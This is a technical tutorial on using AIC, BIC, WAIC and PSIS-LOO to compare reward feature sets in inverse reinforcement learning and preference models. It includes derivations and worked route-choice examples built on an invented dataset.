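# Information criteria and approximate leave-one-out for comparing reward feature sets

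## How a reward model assigns probability to behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, a number for how good each state or action is, and an algorithm searches for behavior that maximizes the total reward. IRL instead starts from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of a person's or animal's states and actions, and looks for a reward that would explain them. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give walking and driving as typical uses, since people do both easily but would struggle to write down what they are optimizing. Economists have studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement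 Learning*, show that the two fields have reached much the same equations.

Reward features are measurable properties of a state, an action or a whole trajectory, such as travel time, that a reward function can weigh. A feature set is the list of features that one candidate model may use. Researchers usually have no true reward to check that list against, but they can check how much probability each candidate gives to what people actually did. AIC, BIC, WAIC and PSIS-LOO are four scores based on this probability, called the likelihood. Computing them therefore requires a rule for turning a reward, which is only a number attached to an option, into a probability.

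### From linear rewards to probabilities

The simplest reward is a weighted sum of features, r = θ·f, where f is the list of feature values and θ the list of weights. The total reward along a trajectory τ is θ·f(τ), where f(τ) is the list of feature totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied this to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. It described each path by 22 numbers, which gave the miles on roads of each type, speed and width, and the number of turns of each kind. Twenty-two weights were therefore enough to rank any route through a network of more than 300,000 road segments. Other rewards have far more parameters, such as a Google Maps model cited by Rawat and Rust, which has 360 million.

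A ranking is still not a probability. If the model said that drivers always take the best route, a single odd detour would have probability zero and would rule the model out. Ziebart and colleagues instead ask for a distribution over paths whose expected feature totals equal the average totals in the demonstrations, written f̃. Many distributions satisfy that, and they take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match. The derivation is short. Maximize −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1. Attach multipliers θ and λ to the two constraints and set the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero:

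−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0

So log P(τ) equals θ·f(τ) plus a constant, and

P(τ | θ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over every feasible trajectory. The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The log-likelihood is the log of the probability the model assigns to the observed behavior. Its gradient with respect to θ, averaged over demonstrations, is f̃ minus the model's expected feature totals, so the maximum-likelihood weights are exactly those that make the expected totals equal f̃. The formula assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that an action determines the next state, as a turn at a junction determines the next road.

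### When chance affects the outcome

When an action can lead to several states, multiplying the formula by the probabilities of the transitions that occurred gives wrong predictions, as Gleave and Toyer explain. Moving a transition probability inside the exponential adds its logarithm to the reward. An outcome with a one-in-ten chance therefore lowers the total by 2.3, and a large enough reward can outweigh that reduction. The model then predicts reckless shortcuts because it treats the driver as able to choose the lucky outcome.

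The repair is to model each action given only what the agent knows when taking it. Working backward from the last step, one computes "soft" values:

Q(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here s′ is the next state, the expectation is over the random dynamics, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At the last step, Q is just the immediate reward. The third line is a softmax choice model, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The log-likelihood of a trajectory is the sum of log π(aₜ | sₜ) over its steps, plus terms for the starting state and the transitions, which do not depend on θ.

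With deterministic dynamics and no discounting, this reduces to the earlier formula. Each step contributes Q − V to the log-probability, which is r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). The intermediate values cancel when these terms are summed along the trajectory, leaving the total reward minus V(s₀), so Z is exp V(s₀).

An example from Ziebart and colleagues shows the effect of soft values. Three equally good paths lead from A to B. Paths 1 and 2 begin with the same action and split later, while path 3 begins with a different action. A softmax over the value of the best continuation gives the two first actions equal probability, so path 3 gets 50% and the other two paths get 25% each. The soft value of the shared first action is higher by log 2 because it leads to two good paths instead of one. With soft values, that action therefore gets a probability of two thirds, and each path gets one third.

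Economists derived this model differently, by assuming that people maximize a reward containing random shocks that the researcher cannot see. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) proves that for linear rewards, Rust's estimator, which is based on this assumption, is equivalent to maximum causal entropy IRL, the step-by-step method above. The likelihood does not require linearity, though, so a neural network can replace θ·f(s, a) without changing the recursion.

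### Listed routes and pairs of outputs

Transport researchers often avoid the sum over all feasible paths by writing down a short list of plausible ones. With a list C, the multinomial logit model gives route i the probability

P(i | C) = exp(θ·fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θ·fⱼ), with j running over C.

This is the maximum-entropy formula with a smaller Z. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, also describe a step-by-step version, the recursive logit, which needs no list, and they state that it is equivalent to the model of Ziebart and colleagues. (Many versions divide the reward by a noise scale first. Choices reveal only the ratio of weights to scale, so the formulas here set the scale to 1.)

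A small invented dataset will serve as the running example. Twenty people make ten route choices each, 200 choices in all, and every choice is among four listed routes. The trips differ, so the feature values change from one choice to the next. If the same four routes came up every time, the data would hold only three independent contrasts, too few to fix six weights. Set A has three features: travel time, distance and number of turns. Set B has those three plus the share of the route on main roads, the average gradient and the number of traffic signals. One of the 200 choices might look like this:

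| Route | Time (min) | Distance (km) | Turns | Main-road share | Gradient | Signals | Probability under Set A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 80% | 1% | 5 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 50% | 3% | 3 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 15 | 7 | 2 | 70% | 2% | 4 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 | 7 | 20% | 4% | 1 | 0.09 |

The last column uses made-up weights of −0.3 per minute, −0.2 per kilometer and −0.1 per turn. These weights give route 1 a reward of −5.6 and route 2 −6.0. If the person took route 2, this choice adds log 0.27, or about −1.3, to the log-likelihood of Set A. The full log-likelihood is the sum of 200 such terms if we treat the choices as independent given the weights.

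Developers of language models collect another kind of behavior: a rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks one. The usual model for this is Bradley-Terry. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, each item has a strength pᵢ above zero, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Write each strength as the exponential of a reward, and the result is a logit model with a list of two:

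P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

With a linear reward, rᵢ − rⱼ is θ·(fᵢ − fⱼ), so fitting the model is logistic regression on feature differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding the same amount to the reward of every output for a prompt changes none of these probabilities. A feature of the prompt alone, such as its length, therefore adds nothing to a linear reward model, however much it varies in the data.

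Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat this kind of reward modeling as part of IRL. The dynamics of text generation are known and deterministic, since each new token is added to the text so far, but the reward is unknown. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model used for optimization only has to put outputs in the right order. However, two rewards with the same ordering can give very different probabilities to the same judgments, and a score based on likelihood will distinguish between them.

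### Why the best fit is a poor guide

Two models are nested if one is a special case of the other. Set A is nested in Set B because giving the three extra features zero weight turns Set B into Set A. A set with travel time, gradient and signals is non-nested with Set A because each can produce patterns of choice that the other cannot. Nesting depends on which probabilities the models can produce, so feature names can be misleading. For example, if "left turns" and "right turns" replace "turns" in Set A, the new set still contains Set A as the case where the two weights are equal.

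Raw fit is useless for choosing between A and B because A is nested in B. The maximized log-likelihood of Set B can never be lower than that of Set A, and in real data it will nearly always be higher, even if the three extra columns are random numbers. Random numbers match some of the 200 choices by chance, and fitting adjusts the weights to those matches. The problem is less obvious with non-nested sets, but it remains because the longer list has more chances to fit noise. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari, 2013) points out that even when the model family includes the true process, predictions of future data will on average be worse than the fit to past data.

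The better target is the expected log predictive density, or elpd: the log probability that a fitted model is expected to give to new data from the same source, summed over as many observations as the researcher collected. In the form that *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) made standard,

elpd = Σᵢ E[log p(ỹᵢ | y)]

where y is the observed data, ỹᵢ is a new observation in the place of the i-th, and the expectation is over the real process that generates behavior. The term p(ỹᵢ | y) averages the model's prediction over the posterior, the distribution of weights that remains plausible after seeing y. For the running example, one can picture the 200 choices happening again over the same lists of routes, with the weights still those learned the first time. The sum presupposes an agreed division of the data into observations, and with repeated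 choices by the same people that division is open to argument.

Unlike the share of choices predicted correctly, the log score takes account of confidence. A model that gives the chosen route a probability of 0.9 scores better than one that gives it 0.4, even if both rank it first. Gelman and colleagues give a more formal reason for using the log score, which is that, up to rescaling, it is the only score that both rewards honest probabilities and depends solely on the probability of what happened.

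Nobody can compute elpd directly, because the real process is unknown. AIC estimates minus twice the expected log probability of new data when the model predicts with its single best-fitting set of weights. BIC approximates minus twice the log of the evidence, which is the probability of the observed data averaged over the prior distribution of the weights. WAIC estimates elpd from posterior draws, correcting for the fact that a model usually fits the observed data better than it predicts new data. PSIS-LOO estimates the leave-one-out sum, which adds up the log probability the model gives each observation after learning from all the others, without refitting the model each time. *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* (Vehtari and Bockting, 2026) uses elpd to mean this sum, which is strictly an estimate of the expected quantity. Lower values are better for AIC and BIC,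 and higher values are better for elpd.

### What a fair comparison requires

Any of the four scores can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the features. First, the candidates must all be scored on the same behavior. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) compares elpd only among models fitted to the same training data. This rule is easy to break by accident. Suppose gradient is missing for ten of the 200 choices, and the software silently drops those ten when it fits Set B. A model that guesses evenly among four routes has a log-likelihood of −277.3 on 200 choices and −263.4 on 190, so Set B would gain almost 14 units from missing data.

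All candidate feature sets must also be compared on the same options. If one analysis lists four routes and another leaves out a route that nobody took, the chance of guessing the chosen route rises from one in four to one in three, which adds 57.5 units of log-likelihood over 200 choices. This problem is especially likely with route lists because the researcher generates them, often by running a shortest-path algorithm under various assumed costs, and may be tempted to generate new lists for a new feature set.

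Transition dynamics affect a model's likelihood in two ways. Rawat and Rust distinguish a full likelihood, which includes the probabilities of the observed transitions, from a partial likelihood, which includes only the actions. Either can be used, but comparing one model's full likelihood with another's partial likelihood is not meaningful. The transition model also affects the soft values, so changing an assumption about traffic changes the predicted actions even when the reward stays fixed.

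Dropped constants are harder to spot. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) leave out the transition term when they sample rewards, which is legitimate because the term is the same for every reward and cancels. In a comparison between two models, it cancels only if both include it or both leave it out. Counts can create the same mismatch. Suppose ten raters judge the same pair of outputs and seven prefer the first. If p is the probability that a rater prefers the first, the log-likelihood of the ten separate judgments is 7 log p + 3 log(1 − p). Modeling them as a count of seven out of ten adds log 120, about 4.8, because there are 120 possible sets of seven raters who could have preferred the first. Z(θ) can't be dropped as a constant because it changes with the weights.

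A comparison of feature sets should also keep the choice rule fixed. Bajgar and colleagues use a softmax over the values of optimal continuations, the rule that gave path 3 its 50%, and they note that each model of the demonstrator has its own likelihood. Changing the rule can change the likelihood substantially. On the Pittsburgh taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues report an average log probability per path of −6.85 for the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 for the rule based on optimal values. A researcher who changed both the feature set and the choice rule could not tell which had produced a gap like that.

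## AIC and BIC: where the penalties come from

AIC and BIC start from the same number, the log-likelihood that a model reaches at its best-fitting weights, and add a charge for every free parameter:

AIC = −2ℓ(θ̂) + 2k

BIC = −2ℓ(θ̂) + k log n

Here θ̂ denotes the maximum-likelihood weights, ℓ(θ̂) is the log-likelihood at those weights, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. For a linear reward with the noise scale set to 1, k is the number of features. The two penalties come from different calculations. AIC's penalty, 2k, estimates how much fitting the weights inflates the model's apparent fit. BIC's penalty, k log n, comes from a large-sample approximation to an integral over all the weights the model allows.

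### The optimism of a fitted log-likelihood

Let L(θ) be the expected log-likelihood of n new choices under weights θ, and let θ₀ be the weights that maximize L. These are the best weights the feature set could have with unlimited data. A researcher who wants to know how well the fitted model will predict wants L(θ̂) but only has ℓ(θ̂), which is too high on average. *Information-Corrected Estimation* (2018) splits the gap into three parts, following a derivation that Takeuchi published in 1976:

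ℓ(θ̂) − L(θ̂) = [ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ₀)] + [ℓ(θ₀) − L(θ₀)] + [L(θ₀) − L(θ̂)]

The middle bracket averages zero, because θ₀ does not depend on the sample. The other two arise because θ̂ misses θ₀. The observed log-likelihood peaks at θ̂, so it is lower at θ₀. The expected log-likelihood peaks at θ₀, so it is lower at θ̂. Near a peak both curves are roughly quadratic, and each of these brackets is about

½ n (θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀ J (θ̂ − θ₀)

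where J is the average curvature per choice, or more exactly the negative of the expected matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). Together they come to twice this amount.

It remains to say how far θ̂ typically lands from θ₀. The score is the gradient of one choice's log-probability with respect to the weights. If I is the variance matrix of the score, then in large samples θ̂ − θ₀ has variance J⁻¹ I J⁻¹ / n. Averaging the quadratic expression over that spread gives

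optimism ≈ tr(J⁻¹ I)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Takeuchi's criterion, TIC, estimates both matrices from the data and adds twice this trace to −2ℓ(θ̂). AIC puts k in its place. *Information criteria for non-normalized models* (2019) gives the condition that justifies the swap: if the model includes the true distribution, I and J coincide, so J⁻¹ I is the identity matrix and its trace is k.

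For example, in a softmax model over listed routes, the score of a choice is the chosen route's feature values minus their average over the list, weighted by the model's probabilities. J is the covariance of the features over the list under those same probabilities. I is the mean square of the score under people's actual choice frequencies. The two matrices are equal when the actual frequencies match the model's probabilities, which requires the right choice rule as well as the right features.

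### When the softmax model is wrong

Suppose a driver chooses between two routes that differ only in time. The faster route saves one minute on a random half of the trips and four minutes on the other half. The driver takes it 80% of the time when it saves one minute and 85% of the time when it saves four. No single weight on minutes reproduces both figures. The best-fitting weight, about 0.53, gives 63% and 89%. The trace is then about 1.28, so AIC's penalty for this one feature is too small. If the driver's frequencies were 60% and 97% instead, the trace would be about 0.74 and the penalty would be too large.

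A wrong noise scale can do more damage. *Towards fully bayesian analyses in Lattice QCD* (2023) considers a Gaussian fit with a misjudged inverse temperature β, which makes the model treat the data as β times as precise as they are. I is then proportional to β² and J to β, so the trace is βk. A softmax model with freely fitted weights avoids this error because the weights absorb the scale, but repeated choices by one person can still push the trace above k if the model treats them as independent.

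Few people use TIC, even though it looks like the obvious remedy. *Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ* (2014) calls the trace estimate somewhat unreliable because its variance is large. According to *Prediction Errors for Penalized Regressions based on Generalized Approximate Message Passing* (2022), the fluctuations are worst when the Hessian has eigenvalues close to zero, as it does when features nearly duplicate one another. *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models* (2025) shows that TIC is undefined for a model with Laplace-distributed errors, because the log-likelihood is piecewise linear and its Hessian is zero, so it can't be inverted.

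AIC often ranks the candidates correctly even when its penalty is wrong. *Combining predictions from linear models* points out that differences in misfit grow in proportion to n, while the error in the penalty doesn't. In the 80%-and-85% example, a second feature marking whichever route is faster would let the model match both frequencies exactly. Over 200 choices, that would raise the log-likelihood by about 7.7, while the penalty error is 0.28. The penalty error matters more when the candidates are all wrong by similar amounts and the fits are close.

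The same example has a problem that no penalty can fix. The added feature improves the score by correcting for an error in the choice rule, and it would do so whether or not the driver cares about being on the faster route as such. A low AIC is therefore evidence about the feature set and the softmax rule together.

### Small samples

The quadratic approximations need n to be large relative to k. The usual small-sample correction, AICc, adds a term:

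AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

With 200 observations, the small-sample correction in AICc adds 0.12 to AIC for three parameters and 0.44 for six, which rarely matters. With 20 observations, it adds 1.5 and 6.5.

The AICc formula assumes linear regression with Gaussian noise, as Zhang, Yang and Ding (2023) explain in *Information criteria for model selection*. In that setting, the residuals are used both to measure fit and to estimate the noise variance, and the resulting bias can be calculated. A softmax choice model has no separate noise variance to estimate, so AICc is only a rule of thumb for route choices or preference pairs. *Finite sample improvement of Akaike's Information Criterion* (2018) reports no known theoretical justification for it beyond linear regression and autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own past. Misspecification shifts AICc even in Gaussian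 regression, and *Information Criteria for Deciding between Normal Regression Models* (2013) warns that the criterion may have little value when the size of that shift is unknown.

In a small choice dataset, some weighted sum of the features may rank the chosen route first every time. The likelihood then keeps rising as the weights grow without limit, so it has no maximum to expand around, and neither AIC nor AICc is justified.

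### BIC as an approximation to the evidence

BIC begins with the evidence under a prior π(θ):

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) π(θ) dθ

Zhang and colleagues evaluate the integral with the Laplace approximation, which replaces the log-likelihood with a quadratic around its peak:

ℓ(θ) ≈ ℓ(θ̂) − ½ n (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

H is the curvature per observation, measured at θ̂. With plenty of data the peak is narrow and the prior hardly changes across it, so one can take the prior's value at θ̂ outside the integral. What remains is the volume under a Gaussian bump, (2π/n)^(k/2) / √det H. Taking logs,

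log p(y) ≈ ℓ(θ̂) − (k/2) log n + log π(θ̂) + (k/2) log 2π − ½ log det H

BIC is −2 times the first two terms. It drops the log prior density at the fitted weights, the constant (k/2) log 2π, and the log determinant of the curvature, none of which grows with n.

The log n comes from the peak narrowing as n grows. In each direction, the peak's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the share of the prior it covers shrinks by the same factor, and each weight adds log √n, or ½ log n, to the penalty. Zhang and colleagues reach the same figure by treating a model as a way to compress data. To send data encoded with the model, the sender must first send the model's weights, and writing each weight to a precision of 1/√n takes about ½ log n units of code.

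Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, proved the result for independent, identically distributed observations and linear models within an exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal and the binomial. He also showed that the leftover terms stay bounded as n grows, though they can still be large enough to decide a close comparison.

### The running example at n = 200

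Suppose that fitting Set A and the larger Set B, which adds main-road share, gradient and signals, to the 200 route choices gives the following results:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Features (k) | 3 | 6 |
| Maximized log-likelihood | −210.0 | −203.5 |
| AIC | 426.0 | 419.0 |
| BIC | 435.9 | 438.8 |

B has the lower AIC and A has the lower BIC. The three extra features bring 6.5 units of log-likelihood, or 2.17 each. For AIC to fall, added features must bring more than 1 unit each on average. For BIC to fall, they must bring more than ½ log n, which is 2.65 here, so 2.17 lies between the two requirements. BIC's threshold passes AIC's at eight observations, as Schwarz noted, and it reaches 4.95 at n = 20,000. (Whether n should be 200 at all, when 20 people made ten choices each, is a separate question.)

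In large samples, twice the log-likelihood gain from a useless feature follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the gain averages half a unit. It exceeds AIC's threshold of 1 in about 16% of datasets, so AIC admits a useless feature at that rate however large n is. It exceeds 2.65, BIC's threshold at n = 200, in about 2% of datasets, and BIC's error rate falls toward zero as its threshold rises with n.

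Three useless features would gain 6.5 units or more in only about one dataset in 200, so noise is a poor explanation for B's better fit. BIC still favors A because it approximates the evidence, which for B averages the likelihood over all the weights that the prior allows. Many of those weights would predict worse than zero weights.

The prior terms that BIC drops matter here. If both sets were equally probable beforehand, the BIC gap of 2.9 corresponds to odds of about 4 to 1 for A. Suppose the three extra weights have normal priors centered on zero, and their estimates are uncorrelated with the rest. If the priors carry as much information as one choice, the log evidence favors A by about 1.5, which is almost exactly half the BIC gap, as BIC would predict. If they carry as much as four choices, which only halves their standard deviation, the log evidence favors B by about 0.5. A researcher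 with real prior knowledge about how much drivers mind hills should not rely on BIC for a comparison this close.

### Predicting choices and finding the true features

AIC is designed for prediction, a goal that makes sense even if no candidate is true. BIC is consistent for identification, meaning that if at least one candidate contains the true process, the probability that BIC selects the smallest such candidate tends to one as the sample grows. That condition is demanding for reward features, because a candidate contains the true process only if its features and choice rule together can reproduce people's real choice probabilities.

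The two aims can favor different models even when the larger one is true. Suppose a feature matters, and omitting it lowers the log-likelihood by 0.01 per choice. Over 200 new choices, omitting it lowers the log-likelihood by 2, while the error from estimating its weight on the first 200 lowers it by only about 0.5, so including the feature improves prediction. By the same large-sample approximation as before, AIC keeps such a feature in about 72% of datasets and BIC in about 38%. With several thousand choices, both would almost always keep it.

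Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable in regression. Yang measured prediction by worst-case error, which is a method's average error under whichever true weights make it largest at each sample size. AIC's worst-case error shrinks at the best possible rate as data accumulate, which makes AIC minimax-rate optimal. Yang showed that no consistent criterion can attain this rate. Bayesian model averaging doesn't attain it either.

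van der Pas and Grünwald (2014), in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, set out the reasoning behind the theorem. The error after model selection comes partly from estimating the weights and partly from choosing the smaller model when the larger one is true. The size of this second part is the probability of that mistake times its cost. To be consistent, a criterion must become ever more reluctant to add a feature. At every sample size there is then some true weight small enough to go undetected but large enough that omitting it costs far more than estimating it. With BIC, such a feature can cost almost ½ log n units of predictive fit over n new choices, against half a unit for estimation. The ratio grows like log n, which is the factor by which van der Pas and Grünwald say BIC misses the optimal rate.

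The problematic weight changes with n. For any fixed nonzero weight, BIC eventually selects the feature, and the loss from missing it disappears. *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (Casella, 2009) uses this fact to characterize the problematic parameter values and shows that consistency and worst-case optimality can coexist once those values are excluded. Whether excluding them is reasonable depends on the subject, and someone studying drivers may have no grounds for ruling out small but real preferences.

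A consistent criterion can also come much closer to the optimal rate than BIC does. van der Pas and Grünwald prove that the switch criterion is consistent and misses the optimal rate by a factor of only log log n, at least for two nested exponential families. The older Hannan-Quinn criterion, whose penalty is slightly more than log log n units of log-likelihood per parameter, does as well. Since log log n is only 2.6 at a million observations, the impossibility result still holds, but its practical effect can be small. At n = 200 the Hannan-Quinn penalty is just above 1.67 per feature, so Set B would win.

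None of these theorems covers inverse reinforcement learning. Yang's theorem is about linear regression. Van der Pas and Grünwald extend it to exponential families when the smaller model is a single distribution, and *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) finds the same conflict in choosing the number of components in a mixture. Van der Pas and Grünwald think the result probably holds much more generally, because the way of splitting the error that leads to it also applies much more generally.

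### The case for each

People who prefer AIC usually doubt that any candidate model is true. *Using Akaike's information theoretic criterion in mixed-effects modeling of pharmacokinetic data* makes this argument about drug concentrations, which researchers routinely approximate with sums of exponentials even though the body is far more complicated. Route choice is surely similar, since nobody thinks six features cover everything drivers care about. If every candidate is an approximation that improves as features are added, AIC is efficient, meaning that its chosen model predicts about as well as the best candidate once n is large. BIC can lack this property because it keeps choosing models that are too small. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* gives pairs of regression models in which the larger one predicts better but its advantage in fit never grows, so BIC selects the smaller one with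 near certainty. Gelman and colleagues object to BIC's target, the posterior probability of a model, which they do not usually find useful. They also consider the name "Bayesian information criterion" misleading.

On the other side, Schwarz argued that Akaike's criterion cannot be asymptotically optimal under BIC's assumptions. BIC also has a practical advantage when a researcher wants to report which features drivers care about, because features that barely pass AIC's threshold often don't hold up in a second study. Zhang and colleagues recommend BIC-type criteria for that purpose. For exploratory work they prefer AIC, since researchers can remove a useless feature in a later, larger study but may never test one they discarded in the first.

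Zhang and colleagues also reject the common advice to use AIC for prediction and BIC for explanation. If a few features have strong effects and the rest have almost none at the available sample size, BIC may well predict better, even if the true process is endlessly complicated. If many effects are small and of varying size, AIC tends to predict better, even when the true model is among the candidates. The ranking can reverse as more data arrive from the same process, so sample size matters as much as any belief about whether true models exist. For worst-case protection, they favor AIC, because BIC's risk can be arbitrarily many times larger than AIC's but not the reverse.

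Yang's theorem doesn't rule out combining efficiency with consistency, because efficiency is a weaker requirement than worst-case optimality. Efficiency concerns one fixed process at a time, and *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) treats combining it with consistency as a separate question. Zhang and colleagues describe the bridge criterion as the only known information criterion that is efficient whether or not a true candidate exists. Its penalty replaces the count k with 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and multiplies it by n^(2/3), so each further feature adds less to the penalty than the one before. The efficiency guarantee is for large samples, though. In the running example, the fourth, fifth and sixth features would have to improve the fit by about 3.5 units each, more than BIC requires, and the bridge criterion picks Set A.

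## WAIC and PSIS-LOO: scores computed from posterior draws

WAIC and PSIS-LOO use the whole posterior over reward weights, represented by a few thousand random draws, whereas AIC and BIC use only the best-fitting weights. WAIC and PSIS-LOO need only one table, which contains the log-likelihood of each observation under each draw.

### Building the table

Researchers usually produce the draws with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), an algorithm that moves through the possible weights and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. For each list of weights θ that it tries, the program solves the planning problem to find the soft values, converts them into choice probabilities, and multiplies the resulting likelihood by the prior. Stan, a program for Bayesian inference, keeps 4,000 draws by default. For the running example of 200 route choices, the table has 4,000 rows and 200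 columns, and the entry in row s and column i is log p(yᵢ | θₛ).

Planning takes the most computation. With four listed routes, no planning is needed, and each entry in the log-likelihood table takes one softmax over four numbers. In a step-by-step model, the soft values change whenever θ changes, so the program must solve for them again. Bajgar and colleagues note that the original Bayesian IRL algorithm does this at every step of the sampler, which can mean thousands of times. If the trips end at different places, each destination needs its own solution. Saving the log-likelihoods while sampling is therefore worthwhile, because keeping only the weights would mean planning again for every draw. Both scores can then be computed from the saved table with simple arithmetic.

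Bajgar and colleagues avoid the repeated planning by sampling the values instead of the rewards. A full set of Q-values determines the reward through R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[Q(s′, a′)], and the likelihood depends only on the Q-values. The method requires the values and the rewards to have the same number of dimensions, so it suits a reward that can vary independently for every state and action. But a linear reward with three features allows only a three-dimensional family of Q-functions, and a sampler that varied every Q-value freely would immediately propose Q-functions outside that family.

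Another shortcut is to replace MCMC with a normal distribution centered on the best-fitting weights. *Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for large data* (Magnusson, Andersen and colleagues, 2019) reweights the draws to correct for the difference between this approximation and the true posterior. The program still has to solve the planning problem for each draw, but no longer for a sampler's intermediate steps. The paper also shows how to score a random subset of the observations, favoring those that are hard to predict, and scale up the result. Suppose a researcher has 4,000 MCMC draws but no saved table, and the 200 trips all have different destinations. Making one quick pass over all 200 trips and then scoring 20 in full takes about 80,200 evaluations instead of 800,000.

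### WAIC and its variance penalty

WAIC estimates elpd by

elpd_waic = Σᵢ log[(1/S) Σₛ p(yᵢ | θₛ)] − Σᵢ Varₛ[log p(yᵢ | θₛ)]

The first sum adds up the log of each choice's average probability across the draws. The second sum, p_waic, adds up the variance of each choice's log-likelihood across the draws, computed from that choice's column in the table. It corrects for the optimism of scoring choices that were also used to fit the posterior. A low variance means the choice had little effect on the weights, while a high variance means the choice depends on something the data leave uncertain and the posterior has shifted toward weights that happen to explain it.

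This penalty is closely related to the one in Takeuchi's criterion. Near the best-fitting weights, log p(yᵢ | θ) is roughly linear in θ, with slope sᵢ, the score. With plenty of data and a weak prior, the posterior covariance of θ is about J⁻¹/n. The posterior variance of log p(yᵢ | θ) is therefore about sᵢᵀ J⁻¹ sᵢ / n, and summing over the choices gives tr(J⁻¹ I). WAIC obtains this trace from the draws, without inverting a Hessian. For the driver who took the faster route on 80% and 85% of trips, p_waic would be about 1.28.

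If the model is true, so that the trace is k, WAIC comes out close to minus half of AIC. On that assumption, the AIC values of 426 and 419 in the running example correspond to an elpd of about −213.0 for Set A and −209.5 for Set B. An informative prior narrows the posterior and lowers the penalty, so knowledge that AIC ignores can change the comparison. (Some software reports WAIC multiplied by −2, in which case lower is better.)

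### Leaving one out without refitting

Exact leave-one-out scoring of 200 choices would take 200 runs of the sampler for every feature set. A rearrangement of Bayes' rule makes it possible to reuse a single run. Write y₋ᵢ for the data without choice i. If the choices are independent given the weights,

p(θ | y) = p(θ | y₋ᵢ) p(yᵢ | θ) / p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

Divide both sides by p(yᵢ | θ) and integrate over θ. The left side becomes the posterior average of 1/p(yᵢ | θ). On the right, p(θ | y₋ᵢ) integrates to one, which leaves 1/p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ). Therefore

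p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) ≈ 1 / [(1/S) Σₛ 1/p(yᵢ | θₛ)]

This is a harmonic mean of the likelihoods. It is also a form of importance sampling, which corrects for draws from the wrong distribution by weighting them unequally. Each draw gets the importance weight 1/p(yᵢ | θₛ). Including choice i in the data makes draws that explain it badly rarer in the posterior than they would be without it, and their larger weights correct for this.

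### One trajectory and four draws

Take one trip from the running example and suppose that four posterior draws give the route actually taken these probabilities:

| Draw | Likelihood | Log-likelihood | Importance weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −1.204 | 3.33 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.25 | −1.386 | 4.00 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.20 | −1.609 | 5.00 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.05 | −2.996 | 20.00 | 62% |

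The mean likelihood is 0.20, and its log is −1.609. The sample variance of the log-likelihoods is 0.664, so this trip contributes −1.609 − 0.664, or about −2.274, to WAIC. For leave-one-out, the mean importance weight is 8.08. Its reciprocal is 0.124, and the log of that is about −2.090.

Most of the gap of 0.184 comes from having so few draws. The sample variance divides by S − 1, which is three here. Dividing by four would give a variance of 0.498 and a WAIC contribution of −2.108, only 0.018 below the leave-one-out value. With thousands of draws, the choice of divisor would make almost no difference.

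The remaining 0.018 reflects a real difference between the formulas. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation* explains it by expanding both scores in the cumulants of the log-likelihood across draws. The first cumulant, κ₁, is the mean and κ₂ is the variance, while κ₃ measures asymmetry and κ₄ the heaviness of the tails. For each observation,

LOO = κ₁ − κ₂/2 + κ₃/6 − κ₄/24 + …

WAIC = κ₁ − κ₂/2 + κ₃/6 + κ₄/24 + …

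The two scores agree in their first three terms, and the next term makes WAIC minus LOO about κ₄/12. For the four draws, κ₄ is about −0.19, so this term makes WAIC lower than LOO by 0.016, which is nearly all of the remaining difference.

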